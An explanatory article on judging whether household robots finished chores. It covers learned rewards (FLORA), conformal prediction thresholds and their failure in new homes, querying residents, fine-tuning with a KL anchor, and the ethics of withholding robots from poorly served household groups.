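If a household does a chore in its own way, the resident could show the robot. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, present FLORA, a method that learns a reward from five demonstrations:

1. A person marks the objects that matter, such as the gripper and the lid of a box. This takes about a minute for each type of task.
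2. Software finds the same objects in each new video and tracks points on them in three dimensions. It keeps their movements and discards colours and background.
3. GPT-4.1 writes short programs that estimate progress from these movements, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in them using three of the demonstrations. The other two help select the best program.

If φ is the program's estimate of progress, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

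$$R'=R+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

This leaves out some bonuses for reaching milestones. R is an ordinary yes-or-no success signal, and γ again discounts later rewards. The robot gains reward by making progress and loses it by going backwards. Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new reward is also best under R alone, so the robot can't learn a different goal from the extra reward.

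The proof takes R as given. If the success detector accepts dishes left in the basin, the best policy may still leave them there. FLORA can make learning faster, but the success detector must still judge the final result correctly.

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks and on three tasks with a real arm: opening a box, inserting a peg and unscrewing a light bulb. None of the tests took place in a home. For the box task, they also changed the scene and reused the reward without retraining it. The table shows successes in 20 trials after the robot had 30 minutes of practice. The comparison is ReWiND, a reward model trained on demonstrations and a large pool of robot videos.

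| Change | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm | 20 | 10 |
| Box moved by 10 cm | 19 | 0 |
| Camera turned by about 45 degrees | 15 | 2 |
| A different box | 18 | 0 |
| Another different box | 17 | 0 |

This is promising for homes with unusual camera angles or crockery. It also suggests a way to avoid the earlier failure, in which a classifier trained on ten perfect demonstrations made policies worse. When Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network trained on the same movements, agreement with the correct ranking of attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

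However, unlike opening a box, putting washed plates on a shelf can be done in any order, and a reward that FLORA learns from one order discourages the others. The method also works less well when something hides the objects, and it takes one to eight hours of computing per task.

The demonstrations also have to vary. In a simulated lever task, FLORA's ranking score in new positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions and 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it. A resident who demonstrates a chore five times with the basin in the same place may therefore get a reward that stops working when the basin moves.

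### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold that limits one type of error without assuming that the scores follow a particular curve. Suppose the company wants the judge to reject at most 10% of finished jobs:

1. It collects K successful episodes that played no part in training the judge. These are the calibration episodes.
2. It gives each a failure score, such as 1 minus the judge's probability of success. If the judge scores the whole episode as it happens, the company can use the highest score, as in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025).
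3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
4. With δ for the error limit (here 0.10), it takes the score at position

$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

5. The judge rejects any new episode that scores above this threshold.

With 19 calibration episodes, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If a new success comes from the same source as those 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of at most 10%.

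Small samples make the threshold unreliable. With 20 episodes and a limit of 5%, the formula picks the highest of the 20 scores, so one odd episode can set the threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that outliers caused some methods to miss many failures in tests with 20 calibration episodes. Calibrating each home separately would therefore require a lot of labelling and still produce an unreliable threshold.

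This procedure limits false failures but not false successes. *SAFE* (2025), which uses a threshold that changes during the episode, has the same limitation. To limit false successes, the company could calibrate on failures instead. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that limits both false failures and failures that the detector doesn't catch early enough.

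One threshold can't always keep false successes to 5% and false failures to 10%. In the earlier bell-curve example, meeting both limits requires the averages for successes and failures to be about 2.93 standard deviations apart. The kitchens just qualify, with a separation of 3, but the single rooms fall short at 2.

### Why the guarantee can fail in a new home

The guarantee depends on the new episode coming from the same source as the calibration episodes. In the same bell-curve example, a threshold of about 0.57 rejects 10% of successes in the kitchens but 39% in the single rooms.

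*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case from medicine. Five models for detecting kidney disease used conformal prediction to give sets of possible answers that should include the right one for 90% of patients. Four of them met this target on test data from the original source, but on another set of patient records, all five models' sets included the right answer for only 21% to 25% of patients. This was meant as a stress test, so household differences may do less damage. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also warns that changes in a robot's surroundings, operators or sensors can undermine conformal prediction's guarantee.

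Calibrating on many homes helps, but episodes from the same home aren't independent. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) handles this by calibrating on whole groups, in this case homes. Using one episode per home is simpler but wastes the other episodes.

Even then, the limit applies to the average over homes like those in the sample, and a few of those homes may account for most of the errors. The company should therefore calibrate separately for each household group, using homes that aren't in its final test.

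Researchers have also tried to make the guarantee hold when the setting changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a version that allows for differences up to a stated size, but this requires knowing how different the new homes could be. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate with unlabelled data from the new setting, using the model's own guesses as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage but gave vaguer answers, and they tested it only on standard sets of small images. A judge that is often wrong in single rooms may produce poor labels.

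### Asking the resident

If one threshold can't meet both limits, the robot can use two. It accepts attempts with high scores, rejects those with low scores and asks the resident about the rest. With the same bell curves and a 5% limit on each error, the robot would ask about 4% of attempts in the fitted kitchens and 31% in the single rooms. At ten chores a day, that is one question every two or three days in a kitchen and three a day in a single room. This method keeps both errors within their limits, but residents have to answer more questions in the homes where the judge is already less accurate.

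*EgoAsk* (2026) gives some evidence about how people react to such questions. Participants taught a household robot about their belongings in three ways: deciding for themselves what to tell it, answering questions afterwards, or answering questions during the task. On average, they rated questions during the task as the most interruptive (3.20, against 2.28 for questions afterwards), but 11 of the 18 participants ranked that method first. Both kinds of questioning also spared people from working out what the robot didn't know.

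So people may accept interruptions that save them effort. But the participants in *EgoAsk* were teaching the robot something new, which is more rewarding than repeatedly confirming that the dishes are on the shelf. The paper doesn't establish how many questions a day people will tolerate over months. The company has to find that out in pilot homes by recording how often residents ignore questions or turn them off.

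It can reduce the number of questions by weighing the cost of a question, $C_Q$, against the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability of success, the robot asks only when

$$\min\{\,p\,C_{FF},\ (1-p)\,C_{FS}\,\}>C_Q$$

The two terms are the expected losses from rejecting and accepting the attempt. With the dishes, if asking a question is a fifth as bad as a false success or a false failure, the robot asks when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With a gas flame, where a false success is 20 times as bad as a false failure, the upper limit rises to 0.99. Like the earlier stopping rule, this rule requires accurate probabilities.

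General questions are the most useful for the time they take. "Where do clean dishes go?" takes a few seconds to answer during setup, and the answer helps with every later attempt at that task. The robot should also occasionally ask about a randomly chosen attempt that it wouldn't normally ask about. Without these questions, the company would have labels only for uncertain cases and wouldn't discover when the reward model is confident but wrong.

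### Training on the missing homes

If the judge can't tell finished from unfinished jobs in a group of homes, it probably needs training examples from those homes. Similar examples removed the income gap in the photograph study by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues. For a robot, the company would have to record episodes in single rooms, include natural failures and have people label them. The computing takes little effort by comparison. Xu and colleagues mention that adapting a general reward model to a task takes eight hours on a single graphics card.

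Fine-tuning can make the judge worse elsewhere. Chen tested a smaller version of RoboJev with different fractions of the fine-tuning applied. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Share of the fine-tuning applied | Familiar robot | Unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| 50% | 86.8 | 69.0 |
| 75% | 89.3 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 89.1 | 61.4 |

Increasing fine-tuning from a quarter of the full amount to all of it raised performance by 5 points on the familiar robot but lowered it by 11 in the unseen laboratories. A company that tested only in the homes it had trained on would see only the gain.

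Chen reduced this problem in the larger model with an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. If $q_0$ is the original model's prediction and q is the new one, training minimises

$$\text{error on the labels}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the predictions are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In unseen laboratories, the chance of ranking a success above a failure was 89.0% with the anchor and 84.7% without it. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the difference may be luck.

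An anchor also preserves the original model's mistakes. Chen applied it to only some data sources, which suggests a way to use it for households. The company could anchor the judge on episodes from kitchens where the judge already works and let it change freely on episodes from single rooms. Nobody has tested this, and the company would have to repeat the test in all four groups after making this change.

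If the frozen encoder loses the necessary detail, the company has to retrain or replace it, which costs far more. One option is to pretrain on less filtered, multilingual data, although this only modestly narrowed the gap between richer and poorer households in how accurately models named household goods.

### Leaving a group out

If the reward model still fails for one group of households, the company has to decide whether to release it to the others. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) discuss the same choice in medicine in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, where a developer can delay release until a system works for everyone, release it to everyone now, or release it only to the groups it serves well.

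One example used to defend the third option is a tool that predicts outcomes for breast cancer patients. Researchers built it with data from almost a million women and left out men, who get the disease about a hundredth as often. Men lose nothing they had before, and including them could lead to bad treatment decisions. Delaying the tool would harm many women without helping any men.

The argument partly applies to robots. A family living in a single room is no worse off without a robot, and a robot that wrongly reports a flame as out could injure someone. But delaying the robot for everyone wouldn't make that family any safer.

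But the case for leaving people out is weaker for household robots than for cancer care. People can die when a medical tool is delayed, whereas delaying a household robot is mostly an inconvenience, except perhaps for disabled people who would rely on it. Vandersluis and Savulescu also find exclusion easier to justify when the missing data is hard to collect, as with a rare disease. Single-room homes are common, so when they are missing from the data, it is usually because of a choice about where to film.

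The most serious objection is that a company that can sell to households with fitted kitchens and promise to add single-room homes later has less reason to do the work, and may never do it. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this risk and call for regulators to check that there is a good reason for the exclusion and that the plan to end it is on schedule. They also want developers to explain the exclusion openly and offer the excluded group another service. *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare and the Problem of Declining Human Expertise* adds a longer-term risk, that the human skills on which small excluded groups depend may decline as everyone else relies on AI. Similarly, home robots could make human helpers scarcer for the families who still need them.

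Instead of withholding the whole robot from homes with floor-level cooking, the company could turn off the automatic verdict for washing-up and stoves, ask the resident to confirm those jobs, and keep the verdict for laundry if it passes its own test. It should tell these households the measured error rates, charge them less to make up for the extra work, and set a date for the next test. If confirming the jobs takes longer than doing them, the company shouldn't rent the robot to these homes yet.
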